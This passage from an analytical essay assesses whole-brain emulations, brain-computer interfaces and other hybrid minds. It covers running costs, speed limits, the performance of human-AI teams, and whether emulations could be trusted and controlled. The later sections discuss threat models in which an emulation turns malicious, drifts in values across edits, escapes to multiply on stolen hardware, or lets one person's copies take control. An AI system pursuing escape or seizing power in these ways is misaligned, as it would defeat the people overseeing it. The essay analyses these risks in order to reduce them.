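### What it costs to run a brain

The memo's estimates suggest that early emulations would be too slow and expensive for any of this. By its calculation, one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. At the central figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

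The main constraint is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the model has to store the strength and recent history of each one. This takes 3 to 5 petabytes, according to the memo. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips. The central estimate is lower because it assumes engineers can safely leave out many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has yet shown. If they can't, the cost is closer to $80,000 an hour.

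Calculation would be the bottleneck instead if the computer updated every synapse at every step. The memo's model takes 10,000 steps per second, but a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so almost all updates would change nothing. The memo therefore assumes that the software updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient.

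Speed has a separate limit. All 20,000 chips must finish each step and exchange signals before any can begin the next. In real time they have 100 microseconds per step, and the memo estimates that the neurons' calculations take about 11. At five times real time they have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times real time they have 10 microseconds, too few even for the calculations.

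At the thousandfold speeds in Hanson's and Salamon's scenarios, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, about a tenth of the time a message takes to cross the network and return. Better chips and networks could raise the limit of five times real time, which the memo does not present as fundamental. But the scenarios that depend on centuries of thought in a few months need a new kind of computer as well as a scanned brain.

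Existing simulations are much slower. The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons, described earlier, used 14,000 processors and ran at about 1/120 of real time. It would have to run about 600 times faster to reach five times real time. Its neurons were also simpler than those in the memo's model.

### When an emulation would be worth its price

If an emulation costs $40,000 per clock hour to run, each hour of its work costs $40,000 at real time and $8,000 at five times real time. The memo assumes that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

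To break even, the emulation's costs would have to halve 5.3 times for a premium of 40 and 7.6 times for a premium of 200 (the base-2 logarithm of the premium). If the cost of computing halved every two years, the emulation would cost the same as the professional in about 11 to 15 years. Costs would have to halve 11 to 13 times to reach the $5 an hour used earlier to illustrate falling wages.

These figures assume that the emulation works every hour it runs. If it worked eight hours out of 24, like a human, its owner would pay for three hours of hardware per hour of work. The premium would rise to between 120 and 600, which would take about seven to nine halvings to eliminate. Shulman's fresh copies would avoid much of this waste, so the memo's more favourable numbers already include part of their advantage.

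Some people's work is worth more than $200 an hour. An emulation that cost $8,000 an hour would cost $16 million for 2,000 hours of work, and the work of a few scientists, executives and performers may be worth that much to someone. An emulation could therefore pay for itself in special cases long before it could replace ordinary professionals.

Engineers might also compress an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. The memo cites an estimate that the brain's useful work may require about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate the brain in detail. If compression lowered the price by the same factor, an hour of an emulation's work would cost between $8 and $40, well below the professional's rate. But according to the memo, a compressed model probably couldn't reproduce how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months or years, which a long research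 project needs.

Cheaper chips would also make purpose-built AI cheaper. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. So even if emulations became cheaper than humans, they could still be worse value than AI.

### Five thousand copies of a scientist

Instead of running one emulation faster, people could run many at once. According to the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. People could run about 5,000 emulations if they used all of those chips, but they would have to switch off all other AI.

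Five thousand researchers produce less than 5,000 times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. A simple assumption is that output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power below one. Growth economists use an exponent like this in their models of research, but its value is uncertain and may differ between fields. With an exponent of 0.3, the 5,000 emulations produce about 13 times as much as one researcher, with 0.5 about 71 times as much, and with 0.75 almost 600 times as much. The exponents that economists use for human teams also may not apply to copies of one person.

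On the square-root assumption, making emulations faster raises output much more than adding researchers. Running every emulation five times faster makes the group five times as productive, raising its output from 71 to about 350 times that of one researcher. Getting the same improvement by adding researchers would take 25 times as many of them. Sotala points out that human organisations can hire more people but can't make them think faster.

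The fleet would cost about $200 million an hour, enough to hire a million human professionals at $200 an hour. By the same square-root rule, those professionals would produce 1,000 times as much as one researcher, compared with 350 times for the emulations. The emulations would produce more value only if each subjective hour of their work were worth about three times as much as an hour of a typical professional's. That is quite possible if the person emulated was an outstanding scientist, because there aren't a million scientists that good to hire.

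At these numbers, emulations could speed up a few important projects but would not yet far surpass human science. If 10,000 people already work in a field, adding 5,000 equally capable emulations working at the same speed raises its output by only about 22 per cent under the square-root assumption. For emulations to dominate, hardware would have to improve enormously, or engineers would have to make the emulations better than their originals.

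### Would the copies all have the same ideas?

Discovery also depends on people trying different things. Suppose a researcher has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem. If 100 independent researchers with the same chance work on it, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If 100 copies all try the same approach in the same way, the probability is still 1 per cent. If they divide into ten groups that follow independent approaches, the probability is just under 10 per cent.

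There is no direct evidence about copied people, but researchers can ask the same language model the same question many times. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used the Divergent Association Task, which involves listing ten words that are as different from one another as possible. GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, and GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70 per cent. The most common word among humans, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of lists.

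The same model can produce more varied output. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, it repeated itself less and its scores went up. At the highest setting, its average score was higher than 72 per cent of the human scores. An emulation's simulated neurons could also have random noise, and its copies could read different books and work with different colleagues. Hanson's objection that frequent resets would reduce innovation applies here, because copies that all start from the same peak moment also start with the same hunches.

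Letting copies live separate lives would make them more varied. Ten subjective years of separate experience would take two years at five times real time and, at $40,000 an hour, cost about $700 million per copy. Scanning a different person would cost billions at the memo's prices, but it would provide a lifetime of different experience at once. Neither cost would be a serious obstacle once hardware was cheap.

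Lack of variety among emulations would also make it harder to reject bad ideas. Scientists rely on colleagues to notice mistakes they have missed. A second copy of a scientist might catch an arithmetic slip, but would probably find the same bad argument convincing. A group of emulations that wanted good criticism would have to include copies of people who disagreed.

### Evidence from purpose-built AI

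Purpose-built AI is the only kind of software mind that anyone can test today, and studies comparing its creativity with that of humans conflict. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, a 2026 overview, reports that humans do better in some experiments and machines in others, probably because the methods differ. It also reports that several studies tested few humans.

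Whether a model outscores humans depends heavily on which humans are tested. On the Divergent Association Task, a set of ten words scores higher the more rarely the words occur in similar contexts. The participants in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, which found GPT-4 ahead of people, averaged 76.95. The 26,585 people in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) averaged 80.86. A model that scored 79 would have been above the human average in the first study but below it in the second.

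The largest comparison here, by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, avoids some of this problem. It tested models released up to June 2025 against 100,000 people. Several models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the more creative half of people. Movie synopses and haikus by human writers also scored higher than the models' on a measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* similarly found that machines were no more creative than people on average and that humans were ahead at the very top.

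Making models bigger has helped, but with diminishing returns. Zhuo and colleagues compared 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores rose by about 1.5 points on average for each tenfold increase in size, but the gains shrank among the largest models. They found the same pattern when the models wrote plot summaries.

Models are also becoming more alike. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots matched or beat humans individually but gave answers very similar to one another's. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) examined 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked the models for unusual uses of everyday objects and measured the distance in meaning between answers from different companies' models. The average distance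 fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40, where zero would mean no measurable difference. On a broader set of prompts, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

Most of these tests measure how varied or unusual the ideas are, which captures only the idea-generating part of creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) also measured whether the answers were appropriate. The more advanced model families gave more appropriate but less novel answers, and smaller models often scored highest for creativity. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful pushes them towards safe answers.

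Mathematics gives a very different impression of what software can do. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. Solving these problems need not involve discovering anything, because their answers are already known. But in October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

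AI agents have done less well at open-ended research than at mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and a newer model might do better. Still, we would expect this difference if machines are already very good at producing candidate solutions but weaker at judging them where no automatic check exists.

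The mathematical results, where they hold up, show that original work doesn't require a biological brain. They are much weaker evidence of how good an emulation would be, because language models learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers can train them on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. An emulation would start with one person's education and then learn as a human brain does, sped up by as much as its owner could afford.

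Emulations may not share the models' weaknesses either. Patel and colleagues suggest that models from different companies could be converging because they share training data or learn from each other's outputs. Emulations of different people would have no such common source, although copies of one person would. If the copy were accurate enough, an emulation of an excellent scientist would also start with her sense of which questions are worth asking.

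## Whether hybrid minds would outperform humans or machines alone

A hybrid mind could use an excellent scientist's judgement without anyone scanning her brain, because she would still be part of it. The machine would add speed, memory and calculation. The combination would plausibly do better than the scientist alone, but it is harder to show that it would do better than the machine alone, because her contribution would have to outweigh the delays and mistakes that come with it.

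### How an interface reads and writes

To read from a brain, surgeons usually place electrodes in or on the cortex, often in the area that controls movement. When the patient tries to move or speak, neurons near the electrodes fire, and the electrodes pick up the changes in voltage. A program called a decoder, trained on the patient's attempts at known movements or words, estimates what the patient intended. A language model can then correct unlikely sequences of words.

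*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that let two paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard. The decoder needed as few as 30 sentences of practice. Typing speed reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words.

To write to a brain, electrodes pass small currents into the tissue, which make nearby neurons fire. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this can give the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch, which improves control of the arm. But today's devices can stimulate the brain in only a limited number of ways, and they are far from being able to write a new memory.

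Speech implants have moved furthest into daily life. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a patient with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, used one independently for two years and works full time. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports that a speech implant user produced 1.9 million words in nearly two years, at an average of about 56 words per minute. Two earlier devices were faster in trials. According to the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, one reached 78 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the other reached 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000.

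The table converts these speeds into bits per second so that they can be compared with human decision-making. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The conversion follows *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), which counts five characters per word and about one bit per character, because most letters in English text are easy to guess.

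| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant in daily use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant, small vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

The 6.5-bit figure is high, because text limited to a 1,024-word vocabulary is easier to predict than ordinary English. Speech implants are now faster than thumb-typing on a phone, but the fastest is still about half as fast as speaking.

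Brain implants may already match a healthy hand at moving a cursor. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim that several of its users have exceeded 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. These are the company's own figures, and such scores depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people reached only about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse, and less than half a bit per second with Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery.

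The highest reported information transfer rate for a brain-computer interface, over 200 bits per second, comes from sheep. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested an implant made by the company Paradromics. They estimate that electrodes on the brain's surface transfer only about 10 bits per second, and electrodes inside blood vessels about 1. According to Paradromics, its electrodes were in the sheep's auditory cortex and the decoder's task was to identify sounds. The preprint *SONIC* reports that the system has a delay of 56 milliseconds.

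This is impressive engineering, but the experimenters chose the sounds, so the test shows how much information a device can extract about what a sheep hears, not how much a person could choose to say. Paradromics itself cautions that the result cannot be expected to carry over directly to other uses.

### How fast people make decisions

Zheng and Meister conclude that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. They count the outcomes a person could have chosen or recognised, take the base-2 logarithm and divide by the time. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so a champion who memorised a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits about 5.

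Slow fingers do not explain these numbers. In blindfold contests, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and solved it in another 7.3. Since a cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, he took in roughly 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do. If his hands had been limiting his speed, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it.

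The figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and some of Zheng and Meister's own examples are well above it, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. For speech, they give both 13 and 39. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) reports the same two values and explains that the higher value measures speech as a series of sounds and the lower as a series of words. Someone following a sentence can often guess the rest of a word from its opening sounds, so the remaining sounds add less information than they seem to.

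Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* objects that movement alone requires far more. It counts 14 major joint groups, each with ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. But the calculation treats every position as completely unpredictable. A knee cannot move very far in a tenth of a second, and a walker's joints move together. Zheng and Meister warn against the same mistake with typing, where counting the keys on the keyboard greatly overstates the information in each letter.

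The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included unconscious control of the body, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The conscious rate is the relevant one here because a hybrid research team would include a human for her ideas, not her physical coordination. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, largely accepts this. In an essay for the company, he writes that the limits of our minds seem to upend the idea of transcendence through brain interfaces, which assumes that slow input and output are what hold people back.

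### Why a wider channel need not speed up thought

Musk wants a faster connection between brains and computers so that people can keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate through it at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate the richness of their inner lives because being able to turn to any of a thousand thoughts in the next second feels like being able to have them all at once.

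Jiang is more cautious and leaves open whether a faster hidden stream of plans or meanings exists. He separates three quantities that people tend to confuse: how many signals the electrodes can carry, how much a decoder can learn from them, and how much the person means to express. Adding electrodes increases the number of signals and often what the decoder can learn, but how much the person means to express depends on how quickly she forms an intention and recognises it as her own.

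A word may become active in someone's brain because she is about to say it, is reading it, or has just decided not to say it. An interface that transmits all such words will produce more words per minute, including some she never chose to say. If she has to confirm each word, the interface has to wait for her. The headband in Bashkansky's scene, where an agent updates a chart because its user briefly thought about lunch, is fast because it skips this confirmation.

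A wider channel would still carry only what the brain produces, and people seem to pursue one line of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Examining a hundred at once would be an enormous advantage, but more electrodes would not make that possible. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome this limit, though he acknowledged that nobody knows why it exists.

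Copying skills directly into the brain poses a different problem. Suppose a device recorded the activity in a pianist's cortex and reproduced it in a beginner's. The pattern would be tuned to the pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, which differ from the beginner's. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He leaves open whether a device could add facts or abstract ideas to the brain, which would matter more to a scientist than being able to play the piano.

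Better electrodes still help because they reduce errors, and a user who rarely has to correct a word communicates faster even if she thinks no faster. The improvement is enormous for someone who cannot speak, but much smaller for a healthy person, who can already speak about as fast as she can decide what to say.

### When the human is the slowest part

Suppose a project takes a scientist ten hours, including two hours of decisions that only she can make. If a machine does the other eight hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 hours, making it about 3.6 times as fast. A machine a hundred times faster makes the project about 4.8 times as fast. Even if the machine finished instantly, her decisions would still take two hours, so the project could never go more than five times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with the human's work as the part that cannot be split up.

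A better interface would raise that limit slightly. If the scientist spends half an hour of her two hours typing and reading from screens, a perfect interface would leave only the hour and a half she spends deciding, raising the limit to about 6.7. Halving the number of decisions she makes would instead raise it to ten. Someone in a hurry therefore gains more by consulting her less often than by connecting her more closely to the machine. This is a serious problem for the hope that merging will keep people in control.

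A project might still need all of the human's decisions if the machine would get them wrong. The hybrid is then slower than the machine alone but better at the job. Researchers can test how often this happens by comparing people who use AI with people and AI systems working separately, which requires no implants.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest such comparison. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 (abstract reproduced by the Living Library), so nearly all of them involved systems far weaker than today's.

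On average, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone puts the difference at 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss. It wrongly describes this as doing worse than either partner alone, but a combination can do worse than the AI and still do better than the person. Combining them may also be the sensible choice when nobody knows in advance which partner is better at the task.

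MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI were most likely to succeed on tasks where people already outperformed AI, and in creating content. When AI was better, giving people the final decision tended to hurt performance. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake reviews, in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and human supervision made the results worse.

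A useful supervisor can become harmful as the AI she supervises improves. Suppose she catches half of the AI's errors but also overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 80 answers out of 100 right, she corrects ten and spoils four, leaving 86 right. If a better AI gets 95 right, she corrects two or three and spoils almost five, so the total falls to about 93. She improves the results only while the AI is right less than about 91 per cent of the time. To be useful beyond that point, she has to overrule fewer correct answers.

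This suggests that combinations of people and AI will beat AI alone in fewer kinds of decision as AI improves, unless people get better at judging when to trust it. Bad AI output matters less in creative work, where a writer can ask for twenty openings, use one and ignore the rest. Her slowness also matters little if she chooses well, but the combination works only as long as she chooses better than the AI would.

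An interface might help with the judgement itself. Jiang mentions that a rich recording could pick up attention, fatigue and signals that accompany errors. A hybrid system could give less weight to the supervisor's corrections when she was tired, or prompt her to look again when her brain reacted as if something was wrong. Neither use requires her to think faster than 10 bits per second. If these uses worked, they would be a better reason to connect a scientist to an AI than the hope of faster communication.

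### Living neurons on chips

Another kind of hybrid combines human neurons with silicon chips, without involving a whole person. The Australian company Cortical Labs uses this kind to play video games. Software turns events in a game into patterns of electrical stimulation, the neurons respond, and software turns their firing into moves. The company introduced an early version, DishBrain, in 2021 with around 800,000 neurons, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'*. DishBrain learned to play Pong, a simple simulation of table tennis.

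In February 2026 the company released a video of about 200,000 neurons playing the shooting game Doom. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the character wandered down corridors and fired at enemies, but played clumsily and often died. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, said in the video announcement that it showed "adaptive, real-time goal directed learning".

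The neurons may be only partly responsible for the system's performance. R&D World found a note in the chip's program stating that the device "performs NO computation". The program passes stimulation to the neurons and sends counts of their firing to a separate computer, which runs the game and the machine-learning models being trained. Those models could have learned to make good use of whatever the neurons did. The team could test this by replacing the neurons' signals with random ones and measuring how much worse the system played. It could also stop training the models and see whether the neurons kept improving.

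A culture of 200,000 neurons has more neurons than the brain of a fruit fly, which can fly, feed, groom and court a mate. This suggests that organisation matters far more than the number of neurons, and a layer of cells on a chip has very little of a fly brain's organisation. A culture with as many neurons as a human brain would need about 430,000 times more, and it would still lack a brain's structure and a person's upbringing.

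Cortical Labs aims to use its chips of living neurons for low-power computing and for testing neurological drugs, and they could be useful for both without being intelligent. Even if the chips improved a great deal, they would be at an intellectual disadvantage to software, because living neurons fire no faster on a chip than in a brain. Laboratories also can't copy what one culture has learned into another, although they can grow new cultures.

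### Minds joined to each other

If a single person can follow only one line of thought, several people with connected brains might follow several at once. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) explores connecting two or more brains artificially, with results ranging from just a better way to communicate to a complete merger into one mind.

They compare a merger to a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each half can respond to some things without the other knowing. If cutting this connection can partly divide a mind, connecting two minds might unite them.

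The connection would run through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works with it as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. One person's exocortex could link to another's, and people might copy and share memories this way without merging permanently. An exocortex could also become a route to uploading, as an ageing person's memory and personality came to depend more and more on the artificial part. Sotala and Valpola add that this might fail if the exocortex was too small to hold a mind or could not take over the work of the deeper parts of the brain.

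They acknowledged that the technology of 2012 was probably several orders of magnitude short of what a merger would need, but regarded the rest as a matter of scaling up. A corpus callosum has around 200 million fibres, while a typical implant of the kind that Zheng and Meister describe has about 100 electrodes. But scale may not be the only problem. The two halves of a brain learn to interpret each other's signals as they grow up together, whereas two adult brains would have to learn this from the beginning. Jiang's pianist and beginner face the same difficulty, and nobody knows how long brains would take to overcome it, or whether they could.

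Even a perfect connection between minds might help a team less than one would expect. Suppose five researchers spend 40 per cent of their time explaining things to one another. If joining their minds made this unnecessary, they could spend all their time on research instead of 60 per cent, and would get about two-thirds more done. They might gain more if one of them could connect facts that only two others knew. But they would also share mistakes faster, and might come to think as much alike as copies of one scientist.

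### Which substrates make the argument strong

Five properties largely determine whether a mind could outperform people and whether people could do anything about it. The table describes what each kind of mind would probably be like if someone built a working one.

| Kind of mind | Copyable | Fast | Editable | Human motives | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Yes | As fast as the hardware allows | Small changes at first | Yes, if the copy is faithful | Every state is readable, but hard to interpret |
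| Interface user | No | Only the machine part | Mostly the machine part | Yes | Only where there are electrodes |
| Neurons on a chip | No | No | By growth and training | No | Only where there are electrodes |
| Neuromorphic AI | Usually | Yes | Yes | Only if builders succeed in adding them | Depends on the design |
| Purpose-built AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if developers succeed in training them | Every state is readable, but hard to interpret |

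The argument that better performance would lead to displacement depends mostly on the first two properties, copying and speed. A mind with both can spread through an economy in months, while other minds must compete one body or one culture dish at a time. The argument is therefore weak for interface users, who take some twenty years to raise and make decisions at human speed. An interface user could still seize power with the help of a very capable AI, but most of the danger would come from the AI, since she could give it the same orders with a keyboard.

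The argument about neurons on chips fails at the claim that they would outperform us. Bigger and better organised cultures might outperform us at some tasks, but each would still have to grow and learn separately. Joined minds would be more capable than their members but no easier to copy. A small group of them might become formidable, as a close-knit company or army can, but it could not multiply as software does.

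Emulations have both properties in principle, but the estimates in the last section suggest that the first ones would cost thousands of dollars per hour of work and run at no more than about five times human speed. The argument becomes strong for emulations only once hardware is far cheaper. It is stronger for neuromorphic AI, which engineers could design for speed and which would not inherit a decent person's motives. Purpose-built AI shares those features and already exists, so the argument is stronger for it than for any emulated or hybrid mind.

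A hybrid could also become fully nonbiological over time. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, we will probably have to give up our biological core entirely, perhaps by replacing the brain one part at a time. Someone who did this would then pose the same risks as an emulation.

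## Whether emulated minds could be trusted and controlled

Someone who replaced her brain with hardware one part at a time would probably say she was still herself, and so would an emulation made from a scan. Other people would have to decide whether to believe them before giving them any power. Bostrom's hope that emulations would be safer than other AI depends on their inheriting human motives. An emulation could lack those motives because the copy was flawed, because life as software changed it, or because engineers altered it.

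### Whether the copy would have the same character

Small changes in brain chemistry alter mood, memory and character. SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, change how people process emotions, and benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, make it harder to form new memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Yet some patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The brain's fast signalling seems to tolerate damage better than the slower chemistry of learning and mood.

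A slightly faulty emulation might therefore talk sensibly, recognise her family and remember her work, while each day's experience changed her a little differently than it would have changed the original. Suppose each day makes her 0.1 per cent less cautious relative to the original. After 1,000 subjective days, which take 200 days at five times real time, she has only about 37 per cent of the original's caution. If the daily errors were equally likely in either direction, they would mostly cancel, and she would typically end up within about 3 per cent of the original. But a wrong update rule is more likely to push her the same way every day. Interviews over a subjective week would not reveal the problem, because she would have changed by less than 1 per cent.

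The first human emulation may not inherit any one person's character. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Many of her settings start as averages across the volunteers, which leaves her incoherent, and the company needs the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error to make her think clearly. Emma is hypothetical, but Schons also expects that modellers will have to combine data from many brains. Knowing the volunteers would not help us much in judging whether to trust her, because her values would come largely from the company's adjustments, much as a purpose-built AI's values come from its training.

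### What life as software might do to her

Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a situation that no human has experienced. The person's friends know how she behaved when she had a body, a family and colleagues who could stop her. Her emulation might wake to find that her body was dead, that everyone she loved thought more slowly than she did, and that a thousand other people had her memories. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* adds that an emulation might gain a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt humans.

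Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, think it highly probable that an immortal emulation would turn against its creators at some point. That is too confident, but a small yearly risk does add up over a long life. If an emulation had a 0.1 per cent chance of turning malicious in each subjective year, she would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 subjective years. She would live through those years in two centuries if she ran at five times real time, or in one year at a thousand times. But the yearly risk might fall as she got used to her new life.

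Her operator could make her life less strange by running her at the same speed as her friends. Gizmodo raises the question of whether emulations would have a right to live in real time. At that speed, an hour of her work would cost $40,000 instead of $8,000, by the cost estimates in the section on performance, so an employer would have a strong incentive to refuse.

Shulman also expects competition to force emulations to accept edits to their minds that would make them more productive but more likely to go insane or acquire different values.

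Engineers who make only small edits, and check each version against the one before, could still let an emulation's values drift a long way. If every version passes by keeping 99 per cent of its predecessor's values, the fiftieth keeps only about 61 per cent of the original's. Comparing each version with the original would catch this drift, but it would be harder to tell whether a particular difference was a fault, since a person who thinks better should change her mind about some things. The unedited emulation could act as a judge, but she might not be able to follow her successor's reasons. Small edits also offer little protection if someone else is making large ones, which is a reason to strictly control who may edit emulations.

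### Whom to copy first

An employer who misjudges the character of someone used as the template for a million emulations would have a million bad employees instead of one. Early choices of template could be especially important, because the first emulations might do much of the work of designing and selecting later ones.

Feygin and colleagues compare choosing the first person to emulate to deciding "what sort of god" we would like. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who is a competent researcher, dislikes conflict, has been happy for a long time, and cares more about the welfare of all people than about power or tradition. They would not choose this person by popular vote. They also recommend a long training period, like the year NASA gave its early astronauts, so that examiners could get to know the candidates and the candidates could change their minds. Following a rule from the Human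 Genome Project, they would exclude project staff, who might feel pressured to volunteer, and staff members' relatives.

These are sensible precautions, but a candidate who wanted power would know what the examiners were looking for. Some of the desired traits could also cause trouble. Someone who dislikes conflict might be unlikely to seize power, but also unlikely to refuse an abusive order or report her operator.

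Copying several people would avoid relying on one person's character. Suppose each candidate who passes the tests still has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If only one person is copied, there is a 5 per cent chance that every emulation is dangerous. If twenty are copied, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them is dangerous, but on average only one in twenty will be. Copying twenty people is therefore safer if the other emulations can restrain a dangerous person's copies, but much riskier if one person's copies can take control of the rest.

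A committee may not get to choose who is scanned. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, his notes on Hanson's scenario, Oesterheld considers what would happen if children adapted to life as emulations better than adults. Since scanning destroys the brain, ruthless governments and psychopathic parents would be the most willing to hand children over. Psychopathy is partly heritable, so it could become more common among emulations. Oesterheld gives predictions of this kind very little weight, but the example shows how the scanning procedure could select for bad character.

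### Computer security

Other emulations might be able to restrain a dangerous lineage, but this would depend heavily on how easily it could break into their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) examines how computer security and the order of earlier discoveries would affect the risk.

They conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) illustrates why with a simulation of 100,000 possible futures, recording which of the required technologies arrives last in each. Computing power comes last in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When computing power comes last, a million dollars is enough to run at most one emulation at first. When neuroscience or scanning comes last,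 computers may already be much faster, and the same money might run a thousand emulations or, in extreme cases, billions. Sandberg warns that the percentages depend strongly on his own guesses.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, because there would be more emulations at the start. If those scans came from many different people, it would be harder for one person's copies to dominate. But this order also makes a sudden jump more likely. Sandberg's simulation suggests that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after a long period without publicly visible progress, during which computers would have kept improving. People might therefore have to choose between having a varied population of emulations and having emulations arrive gradually.

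An emulation needs processor time to run. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to that time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it. In a world like their scenario "The Attacker Always Wins", a government that broke into a foreign data centre could gain a workforce or an army, and an escaped emulation could multiply without paying for hardware.

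The size and cost of early emulations would make them hard to steal. Sending a file of 3.5 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about a month, and the thief would then need some 20,000 chips working in sync to run it. An emulation that could run on an ordinary office computer could hide almost anywhere. This is another reason to think emulations would be safer if they arrived early.

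Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. Outsiders could find mistakes in the software, and many groups could run emulations, so no one could easily gain a secret lead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone able to steal processor time would already have the software to run emulations on it. They tentatively favour open research and free software because they see some reason to expect that computers can be secured.

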